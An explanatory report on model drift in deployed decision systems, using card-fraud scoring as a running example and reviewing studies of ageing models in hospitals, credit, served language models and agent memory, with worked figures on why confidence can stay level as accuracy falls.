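# Model drift in deployed decision systems: how small errors pass local checks and grow downstream

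## What is model drift, and who depends on a model's outputs?

Model drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model's outputs match reality. Most of these models are statistical programs that estimate the answer for a new case from patterns in past ones, such as card payments that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent. Banks, insurers and shops keep these models in use for months or years. In that time customers change their habits, criminals change their methods, engineers alter the data feeds, and someone may replace the model with a newer version. Any of these changes can make the outputs worse, and the term "model drift" covers all of these causes.

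Other systems often act on a model's outputs without checking them. The model that produces an output is the upstream model, and whatever uses that output (another model, a rule, an analyst's report, or a person) is a downstream consumer. How much harm drift causes depends on its size and on what the consumers do with the output.

### From a payment to a decision

A decision model takes an input, X, and computes a score. For a card payment, X might include the amount, merchant, country and hour, along with summaries of the cardholder's past spending. A rule then makes the decision by comparing the score with a threshold that people have chosen. The true outcome, Y, becomes known later. In this example, Y is whether the payment was fraudulent. Data scientists call a recorded outcome a label.

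Card fraud is a useful example because practitioners have described real systems in some detail. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control, based on an industrial partner's system. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance within milliseconds. Hand-written rules then deny requests that look plainly fraudulent. A second set of hand-written rules scores the payments that got through, and a trained model estimates the probability that each is fraudulent. Finally, investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments, but they have time for only a few alerts a day.

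Many firms use more than one threshold. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the common two-threshold arrangement, in which a firm approves payments scored at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. The payment company Stripe describes a system in use in its guide for merchants, *Transaction risk prevention*. Scores run from 0 to 99. A score of 65 or more means elevated risk, and merchants on some plans can have those payments reviewed by hand. A score of 75 or more means high risk, and Stripe blocks the payment by default. A one-point error therefore makes no difference to a payment scored 30, but raising a score from 74 to 75 is enough to block a payment by default.

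The output distribution is how often the model gives each of these scores or decisions over a period, such as a day or a month. A fraud team might find that its model blocks 0.3% of payments and sends 1% to review every month. These figures are easy to collect because they need no labels, but they are ambiguous because two periods with similar scores may call for different policies, as Deng points out.

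Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. If a scorer puts the chance of fraud at 0.10 and the system treats the payment as genuine, its confidence in that answer is 0.90. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct. In Bambora's *Risk Thresholds*, another payment company's guide, a score of 10 means a 10% probability of fraud. To test whether that score is calibrated, one would collect many payments that scored 10 and check whether about 10% were fraudulent.

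Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it differs from skill. If two payments in every thousand are fraudulent, a model that gave every payment a score of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding fraud.

### Three kinds of shift

The standard way to classify changes in the world starts from the joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of input and outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the two equivalent ways of splitting it:

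P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y) is the base rate of outcomes. P(Y|X) is the chance of fraud given what a payment looks like, which is what a fraud scorer estimates. P(X|Y) describes what fraudulent or genuine payments typically look like. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these four.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X). Suppose a bank starts selling its card to students, and small online purchases late at night become a larger share of payments. A purchase of that kind is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before. The risk is that the model now scores more payments of kinds that were rare in its training data, for which its estimates were never very good.

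Label shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. A data breach puts a batch of stolen card numbers on sale, and fraud doubles from two payments in a thousand to four, while the thieves go on buying the same sorts of things. Take a scorer that flags 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine payments. Neither percentage moves, because fraudulent and genuine payments each look as they did. The results for a million payments do move:

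| Per million payments | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 4,990 | 4,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 39% |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 800 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, has improved a good deal, but the number of missed frauds has doubled. As Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, accuracy and precision depend on the base rate, so they can rise or fall even when the model separates the two classes as well as ever, and some automatic drift detectors then raise false alarms.

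Concept drift changes P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, fraudsters notice that small supermarket payments go unchallenged and start testing stolen cards with them. A £12 grocery payment that was almost certainly genuine last year is now a warning sign, but a model trained on last year's data will still give it a low fraud score. Fraud detection is especially prone to concept drift because fraudsters adapt on purpose, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls adversarial drift. Honest customers also change their behaviour. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, lists evolving purchasing habits alongside fraudsters' new techniques.

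The three kinds of drift can overlap. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves the term concept drift for cases where P(X) stays fixed. This lets experiments isolate one change, but in practice a new fraud technique will usually alter the mix of payments, and so P(X), too. For this reason, *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses broader definitions that allow one episode to count as several kinds of drift, and calls drift "pure" when only one part of the distribution has changed.

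Label shift also changes P(Y|X). By Bayes' rule, a payment that merited a score of 0.10 before the breach merits about 0.18 after it, because the odds of fraud have doubled for every payment. We can calculate this correction from the new base rate. From here on, concept drift means a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes that adjusting for the base rate would not correct.

Some drift starts inside the organisation. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) lists failed processing jobs and corrupted data pipelines among the causes of shifting data. If a faulty job fills in "domestic" wherever the country field is empty, the scorer receives some foreign payments labelled as domestic. This is also model drift, because the outputs match reality less well even though customers and criminals haven't changed their behaviour.

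### When the truth arrives

A bank can't count all of its fraud model's mistakes the same day, because fraud labels are delayed labels, true outcomes that become known only days, months or years after the decision. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports the delays in one real system. The system had blocked only 1% of affected cards one hour after the first fraud on each, 30% after a day, and a large majority after a week to ten days.

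The rest can take far longer. The payment processor Adyen tells merchants that cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as purchases of trips or pre-orders. Article 71 of the European Union's Payment Services Directive lets customers report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months after the debit.

Banks do not wait that long to use the data. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment that nobody has disputed after a set period, for example a month, counts as genuine by default and joins the training data. Some of those labels are wrong, because a fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed is recorded as a genuine purchase.

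Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria give the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A blocked card payment poses the same problem, because no money moved and there is no charge to dispute.

### The system as a graph

Consumers of a score often produce outputs of their own, which other consumers then use. These dependencies are naturally drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) defines an "inference graph", whose nodes are components that use learned predictions and whose arrows run from each component to those that take its output as input. This report uses a broader graph, whose nodes also include fixed rules, databases and people. The inference graph has no loops, but a real system may well have them, because today's decisions can end up in tomorrow's training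 data.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to keep customers who are about to leave. One model estimates each customer's risk of leaving, and a second uses that estimate to rank promotions. If the first model's data requests time out, its predictions shift, which changes the ranking even though nothing is wrong with the second model.

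The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, advises banks to assess the risk of their models both individually and in aggregate, and counts "interactions and dependencies among models" as part of the aggregate. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A rule that blocks every payment above a certain score would probably fall outside that definition, even though the rule turns an error in the score into a refused payment. Tracing errors therefore requires examining the rules and the people acting on a model's outputs, as well as the models.

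The running example from here on is a card-fraud scorer in an imaginary bank. For each payment it returns a probability of fraud, and that number has three consumers:

| Consumer | What it does with the score | When the bank learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Refuses the payment at 0.90 or above | Within hours if an honest customer complains; otherwise perhaps never |
| Human review queue | Holds payments from 0.50 up to 0.90 until an investigator has contacted the cardholder | Usually within days, for the cases an investigator gets to |
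| Credit-limit model | Takes the customer's average score over the past three months as one sign of risk, and raises or lowers the limit | Months or years later, when the customer repays or defaults |

Payments below 0.50 go through, and the bank learns about those from disputes, over the weeks and months described above.

The consumers use the same score differently. The block depends only on which side of 0.90 a payment falls. The queue has a limited number of investigators, so it is sensitive to how many payments fall in the middle band. The credit-limit model uses the size of the score, including low scores that cause no action anywhere else. If the scorer began to give travellers 0.20 instead of the correct 0.10, the block and the queue would barely change, but frequent travellers' credit limits would shrink. Those customers' later borrowing and repayment would not reveal the error,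 because the record of a missed repayment does not include the fraud scores that helped to set the limit, and a customer whose limit was too low borrows less.

A local check tests one component against its own tolerance, without regard to what the consumers do with the output. It's a sensible kind of test, and a calculation shows how little it may reveal about the whole. Suppose a result passes through five stages, say a merchant database, a customer profile, the fraud scorer, a reviewer and the credit-limit model. Each stage is right 98% of the time, errors at different stages are independent, and no later stage ever repairs an earlier mistake. A result is then correct only if all five stages got it right:

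0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

If a system has five stages and each is 98% accurate, multiplying the accuracies gives 90.4% correct results. If every stage falls to 97%, only 85.9% are correct. A check with a two-point tolerance would pass each stage's one-point loss, but the system as a whole has lost four and a half points. Wrong results have risen from 9.6% to 14.1% of the total, an increase of nearly half.

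The total loss of four and a half points is slightly less than the sum of the five one-point losses, so no stage magnified the errors it received. The damage comes entirely from small losses that accumulate where nobody adds them together. The calculation rests on strong assumptions. In practice, errors tend to occur together, reviewers catch some of them, and a consumer may ignore a small mistake or turn it into a large one. The result can therefore be better or worse than 85.9%. Later sections examine each assumption.

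## How do a model's outputs and accuracy change over months and years?

A component's accuracy can fall from 98% to 97% for at least four reasons. The world or the upstream data may change, as in the fraud examples above. An outside company that serves the model over the internet may replace or reconfigure it. An AI agent (a language model that works over many sessions and keeps notes between them) may answer differently because its notes have changed, even though its weights, the numbers set in training, have not.

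Researchers have measured all four. Decline is common, but its speed and shape vary too much between models for anyone to give a general rate.

### What the 91% figure counts

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) is often misquoted as showing that 91% of companies' AI models fail within a year. In the experiment, Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested models they had trained themselves, and they set no one-year limit.

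The study used 32 datasets from four fields: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting delays at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 large US stocks. It applied four standard kinds of model to each dataset, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. The models were ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients; random forests, which average many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones; and neural networks.

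The researchers deliberately chose stable conditions. They excluded datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly and kept only model-dataset pairs that performed well at first, with the model accounting for 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

The ageing test imitated deployment. Each run picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and then measured the model's error on data from a random number of days later. The researchers ran 20,000 of these simulations, with model ages that reached several years on the longer datasets. For each run they computed a relative error:

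E_rel = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled. Plotting these values against the model's age gives an ageing curve for each pair.

The error curves took several forms. In some pairs the error rose gradually and occasionally fell again. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network predicted well for about a year before it broke down, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In a third group the median error barely changed but the spread widened, so a monthly average would have looked fine while individual predictions became less reliable. Some errors also rose and fell yearly, even for airports and clinics whose data showed no visible seasonal pattern. Someone comparing such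 a model's error from one month to the next could easily mistake a seasonal change for decay or recovery.

Vela and colleagues saw degradation of at least one of these kinds in 91% of the 128 pairs. They state no minimum size, so a slight decline counts the same as a severe one. The pairs are also not 128 independent pieces of evidence, since 15 of the datasets cover US airports and 11 cover US stocks.

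A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error depends only on the joint distribution P(X,Y). If the error rises by more than chance would explain, that distribution has changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their experiment does show that a change too slight to notice in a plot of the outcomes can make one model much less accurate without affecting another.

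### Time does not degrade every model

A year earlier, *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) had found cases where models' performance held steady or even improved. The study used four tasks whose right answers do not depend on the date: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, classifying product reviews as positive or negative, and assigning newspaper articles to sections. The tweets covered six years and the other texts covered 18. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, on a scale of 0 to 100.

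| Task | Trained on the oldest data, tested on the next period | Same model, tested on the last period | Trained on recent data, tested on the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Review sentiment | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper section | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

As the models aged, their scores rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, but training on recent data helped on all four. A model can therefore improve over time and still do worse than a replacement trained on recent data would.

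The score for tweets probably rose because the 2019 tweets were easier. Every version of the model tested on both years scored nearly ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2018, whatever year its training data came from. A frozen model's score over time depends on both how well the model still fits and how hard the cases are.

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues held the test period fixed and varied the age of the training data. Over five years, the drop in F1 ranged from about one point for predicting a Yelp review's star rating to as much as 40 points for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet. The party task also had a large label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

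General pre-training seems to offer some protection. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a network on the tweets from scratch, its score fell from 21.8 to 10.1 over the same years that RoBERTa's rose. Both papers used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

### Recent evidence from hospitals, fraud and credit

Medical researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

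By that measure, some models decline little over many years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each admission year from 2008 to 2017, and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on data from nine years later. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881.

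A model that ranks cases well can still be poorly calibrated, though. In a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) found that a model kept ranking patients about as well as before but came to predict too many deaths. The paper calls this level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct. Structural drift requires refitting the model because the weight of each predictor has to change. The model showed level drift even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed between the earlier and later years, because those changes partly cancelled out inside the model.

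Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found a steadier decline in a much larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated them every quarter until 2023 on nearly 1.6 million further operations. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three models, most of all for readmission, where the actual rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The readmission model identified a growing share of the patients who were readmitted, even as its overall accuracy fell. Automatic recalibration restored that model's accuracy and calibration. For the other two models, it stabilized calibration but did not restore accuracy.

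An organisation can also make its own model less accurate by improving its service. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (2026) describes models that estimated which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Managers then changed the staffing and consolidated skills, and fewer callers hung up. Models trained on basic features from before the changes scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the final period, which is worse than guessing, because the callers they rated more likely to hang up had become less likely to do so than the others. Adding data on how the centre was operating raised the score of one of the old models to 0.715.

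*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud model that flags unusual payments through four successive periods. The unchanged model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its PR-AUC, a summary of precision across all thresholds, fell by 46%. The steepest drop came as the fraud rate declined from 3.49% to 3.13%. That relative decline of about 10% can lower precision by about 10% at most, so label shift, the change in the fraud rate itself, explains only part of the loss.

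Retraining raised F1 by 6% to 10% over the old model, but the retrained models declined too, and the best of them reached only 0.22 in the last period. The version trained on the third period also had the best F1 on the first period, so some of its advantage must have come from better training examples rather than more recent ones.

Recent evidence on credit models concerns their inputs more than their accuracy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) applied a monitoring tool to loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, as if the lender had kept a model from 2008 in service until 2018. The tool's cumulative drift score reached 26.74, above its alarm level of 20. The same tool found almost no drift in a well-known set of card payments. A lender would normally refit its model several times in a decade, and the paper presents the Lending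 Club run as a stress test. The drift score also doesn't measure how many more loans the old model would have misjudged.

### A sudden rise in sepsis alerts

Outputs can change sharply without anyone knowing whether accuracy has changed. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

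Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts across four health systems, using the same threshold throughout and at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
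| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share in the last row rose partly because hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, which kept many of the healthier patients out of the hospital. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy. At least two explanations fit their counts. The remaining patients may have been sicker, in which case many of the extra alerts were correct and the model was responding properly to a covariate shift. Or patients without bacterial sepsis may have had the same fever and fast breathing because of COVID-19, which would be concept drift. Telling these apart would have required the patients' diagnoses, but the extra alerts created more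 work for nurses in either case.

### When the upstream data change

The clearest recent evidence on faulty or late inputs also comes from hospitals. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four AI systems over 18 to 24 months of routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their input definitions during that time.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC in the first six months | AUROC afterwards |
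|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In the first two systems calibration slipped within months, while the AUROC had hardly moved.

Over the same period, the systems received less complete data. The ward and sepsis models increasingly ran before recent vital signs, laboratory results or completed notes were available. If a patient's blood test came back an hour late, the model received different inputs than it did for an otherwise identical patient whose test was on time.

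Kopanitsa then checked which changes accompanied worsening calibration. On a standardised scale, where zero means no association, missing inputs scored between −0.21 and −0.42 across the four systems, while changes in patient demographics scored between −0.03 and −0.06. These associations come from four anonymous systems at one organisation and may not be causal. Busy periods, for example, might both delay the data and bring in unusual patients. Still, the results suggest that missing data may worsen calibration, and retraining may handle that problem badly. If the laboratory feed is late, a retrained model may learn to do without the results, when it would be better to fix the feed.

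### When the provider changes the model

Many firms now use a language model that another company runs. They call the model by name and cannot inspect it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration that such a model can change. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT.

The result that caught the public's attention concerned prime numbers. The researchers first tested 500 numbers, all prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

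A rebuttal essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, soon pointed out that a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on such a test. It reported that, on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite. It argued that the model's behavior had changed but its capability had not, because neither version could do the task. The essay also objected to the coding test, which checked only whether the output would run as it stood. The June version had begun to add text around its code, and the test counted that as failure even if the code was correct.

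Chen and colleagues then ran a balanced test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score can be reconciled with the rebuttal because the two tests used different composites. The rebuttal excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which divide by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could often identify those. By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped working through the steps, even when told to, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four.

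The distinction between a model's behavior and its capability matters less to a firm whose software reads the answers. A program that expects only code fails when the model adds an explanation, and the essay agrees that such changes make it hard to build reliable products.

A model's outputs and accuracy tend to change in steps. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its F1 score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07 to 48.20 between March and April, then changed little from April to May, which suggests a new version. Some variation is ordinary noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. But on one of their arithmetic tasks, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between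 March and June.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026) distinguishes two ways a served model can change. In version drift, the model behind the name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance its safety filters, default settings or hardware. In product drift, the provider retires the model or puts a different one behind the name. Google did the latter openly in October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

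Facchini tested whether a model's behaviour stays the same when its version name does, by having a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in a start-up. Every request used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university. The model answered 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same 5,400 a year later. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, by 0.47 standard deviations the first time and 0.37 the second. A small premium for founders with French names disappeared. Five weeks after the second round, the elite-university premium was 0.38, so its earlier fall was not just short-term fluctuation.

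The statistical support is moderate. A joint test of nine such preferences found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single preference passed the strictest test. In 2025, Facchini did not record which model the provider reported serving, and cannot say whether version drift or a silent substitution caused the change. An investment preference has no correct answer, so the experiment shows a change in outputs, not a loss of accuracy.

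Providers' notice periods give customers limited protection. Facchini found that the stated periods for generally available models ranged from zero to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study.

### When an agent's memory changes

An agent can also drift when its operator keeps the same model and the provider changes nothing. Suppose a fraud investigator uses an assistant that keeps notes on hundreds of merchants. After a year the notes are longer, older and full of similar entries, and the assistant's answers depend on them.

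AgingBench, first published in May 2026, measures this kind of decline. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems with six language models in six settings, such as managing a software project or tracking someone's budget and diet. In the main experiments the agent had 50 sessions of generated conversation, and the longest runs had 200. The conversations included planted facts, some of which changed later, and similar facts added as distractions. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers asked the agent about the planted facts and marked its answers against a key.

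They distinguish four mechanisms of ageing, each with its own measure of loss:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What the loss measures | Lowest and highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent shortens or rewrites its notes and drops a detail it will need | Share of facts missing from memory at the end | 0.00 to 0.97 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 0.03 to 0.59 |
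| Revision | A fact has changed but the agent gives an old value | Share of changed facts answered with an old value | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| Maintenance | An operator replaces the model that looks after the notes, or moves or clears them | Extra facts lost, compared with a run left alone | −0.21 to 0.64 |

The negative figure in the last row means that one system kept more facts after a new model took over its notes.

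No memory system did best on every measure. One that repeatedly condensed its notes lost 97% of the planted facts when it ran on a recent OpenAI model, but it gave an outdated value for only 4% of the facts that had changed. With the same model, a system called MemoryOS kept every fact but gave an outdated value 85% of the time, because it still stored the old versions.

A stronger model improved only the steps that the model itself performed. The simplest system stored the full conversations and retrieved the passages that best matched each question. Its interference loss was 0.37 with both an older, weaker OpenAI model and the newer one. The model often did not receive the right passage, and better reasoning could not make up for that.

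These errors were hard to see because the older model rarely declined to answer. As similar entries piled up in that simple system, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The instructions had asked only for a value, which discourages an agent from declining to answer. But Zhu and colleagues also tried indirect requests, such as drafting an email that depended on a remembered detail, and accuracy fell further. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and the model asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

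## Why can confidence stay steady while accuracy falls?

A decision model's answer comes with a confidence, unlike an agent's draft. A frozen model computes that confidence from the input, without using the true outcome, so the number can mislead a team that relies on it to judge how well the model is working while waiting for true outcomes.

### The score depends only on the input

Let f(x) be the score that a frozen model gives to an input x. Take any range of scores A, such as 0.90 to 1.00. The share of cases that score in that range is

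P(f(X) ∈ A) = P(X ∈ {x : f(x) ∈ A})

The right-hand side is the probability of drawing an input that f maps into A. It depends only on f, which is frozen, and P(X), not on P(Y|X). So if P(X) stays the same, every score range keeps its share of cases, however P(Y|X) changes. Mean confidence stays the same too, as does any other figure computed from inputs and scores alone. This also holds for a model that adds random variation to its answers, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the outcome.

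Accuracy does depend on P(Y|X). If ŷ(x) is the model's answer to input x, then

accuracy = the average, over P(X), of P(Y = ŷ(x) | X = x)

Suppose a model gives 80% of its answers with confidence 0.95 and 20% with confidence 0.70, and is perfectly calibrated. Then concept drift makes it less accurate on the first group:

| | Share of cases | Confidence, before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
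|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 0.95 | 95% | 85% |
| Second group | 20% | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 0.90 | 90% | 82% |

Mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 in both periods. In every 10,000 cases, total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,800. If a firm automates the first group and has people check the second, its unchecked errors grow faster than the total, tripling from 400 to 1,200.

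Concept drift usually changes P(X) at least slightly, but in fraud the change can be very small because so few payments are fraudulent. Say the imaginary bank handles a million payments, including 50,000 small grocery purchases, ten of them fraudulent. Fraudsters then switch 200 of their other purchases to small groceries. Small grocery purchases grow from 5.00% to 5.02% of all payments, which nobody would notice, while the chance that one is fraudulent rises about twentyfold.

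*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* used 1.37 million Lending Club loans to test what happens when recorded outcomes change but inputs do not. The share of loans with flipped outcomes was 3% in the first year after training and rose to 25% in later years. Four monitors tracked the scores, the inputs, the confidence and the entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options). None of these measures could change because the inputs stayed the same, and none did. The paper presents this result as a check that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors.

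A second comparison is closer to what a lender might see. The author added random noise to three of the inputs in two copies of the data, then flipped up to 20% of the outcomes in one copy. The monitors reacted to the noise but gave identical readings for both copies. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that, without labels, a detector can find concept drift only if the inputs also change. Even then, as the two copies show, the size of the alarm reflects the change in the inputs and may be a poor guide to how much accuracy has fallen.

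### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

When the inputs change, a model's confidence can change without falling. Logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 2 gives 0.88, a z of 4 gives 0.98 and a z of 8 gives 0.9997. If a large payment raises z, a payment far larger than any in the training data raises it further, so the model assigns its most extreme probabilities where it has no training examples.

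The loan experiment probably contains a case of this. The author ran its 2008 model, a logistic regression, on 2013 loans after adding noise with twice the normal spread of each affected input. Entropy fell from 0.765 on the real data to 0.736 on the corrupted data, so the model was, on average, more certain about the corrupted data. The distribution of confidence also moved slightly closer to its 2008 shape. A team that watched only those two figures would have mistaken the corruption for a small improvement, although the monitors on the inputs and scores did detect it.

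More recent evidence comes from typed decision models, which arrived in 2026. These models take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a form software can act on. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested two of them: Jev, available only through its vendor's interface, and Laya, whose weights anyone can download.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the worked example above, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.08. Jev's ECE varied widely between tasks:

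| Task | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|
| Commands to a voice assistant, in Portuguese | 0.020 |
| Topic of a news headline | 0.076 |
| Fake or real news, in Portuguese | 0.087 |
| Fact-checkers' rating of a political claim | 0.162 |
| Sentiment of a financial tweet | 0.171 |

The ECE doesn't measure whether a model is too confident or too cautious. For the political claims, Brom and Weigang also report that among Jev's most confident answers, confidence was 0.82 but accuracy was only 60%. The vendor doesn't publish Jev's training data, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar each task was. Some of these questions are also hard because a claim's wording often doesn't contain enough information to predict its rating. A well-calibrated model would have reported much lower confidence.

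Small changes to a familiar input can have the same effect. Brom and Weigang searched for the typos that would do the most damage to a version of Laya fine-tuned (trained further) on Portuguese commands. One typo changed its decision on 27.5% of 200 commands, and three typos changed 77.5%. The decisions that changed had a median confidence of 0.9999 before the typo, so the scores gave no sign that they were fragile. In one example, a single wrong letter in a question about cat groomers made the model classify it as a request to play a game. Its confidence was 0.9993 before the typo and 0.92 after. In another example, the confidence in the wrong answer was only 0.33, low enough that most systems would send the decision to a person. These were worst-case typos, and random ones do far less harm.

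Malware classifiers constantly receive unfamiliar inputs because attackers keep writing new programs. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examined classifiers designed to adapt to drift and found a gap between their reported performance and the reliability of their confidence over time. When confidence is unreliable, cases with a high risk of error can pass filters meant to hold back doubtful ones.

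### Changes that cancel in the average

A monthly mean can also stay level because some cases gain confidence while others lose it. For example, two changes could affect the earlier model, whose mean confidence is 0.90, in the same month. A new kind of payment replaces a tenth of all cases, taken from the 0.95 group, and the model gives these payments a confidence of 0.55, which is about right. Meanwhile, the faulty data job described earlier marks some foreign payments as domestic. The payments that used to get 0.70 now look ordinary and get 0.90, but the model is still right about only 70% of them.

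| | Share of cases | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar payments | 70% | 0.95 | 95% |
| New kind of payment | 10% | 0.55 | 55% |
| Payments with the wrong country | 20% | 0.90 | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 0.90 | 86% |

A histogram of the scores would show this change, because the scores at 0.70 have vanished and new ones have appeared at 0.55 and 0.90. But a histogram isn't always enough. It would have stayed the same if the new payments had scored 0.95, like the ones they replaced, and the data job had worked.

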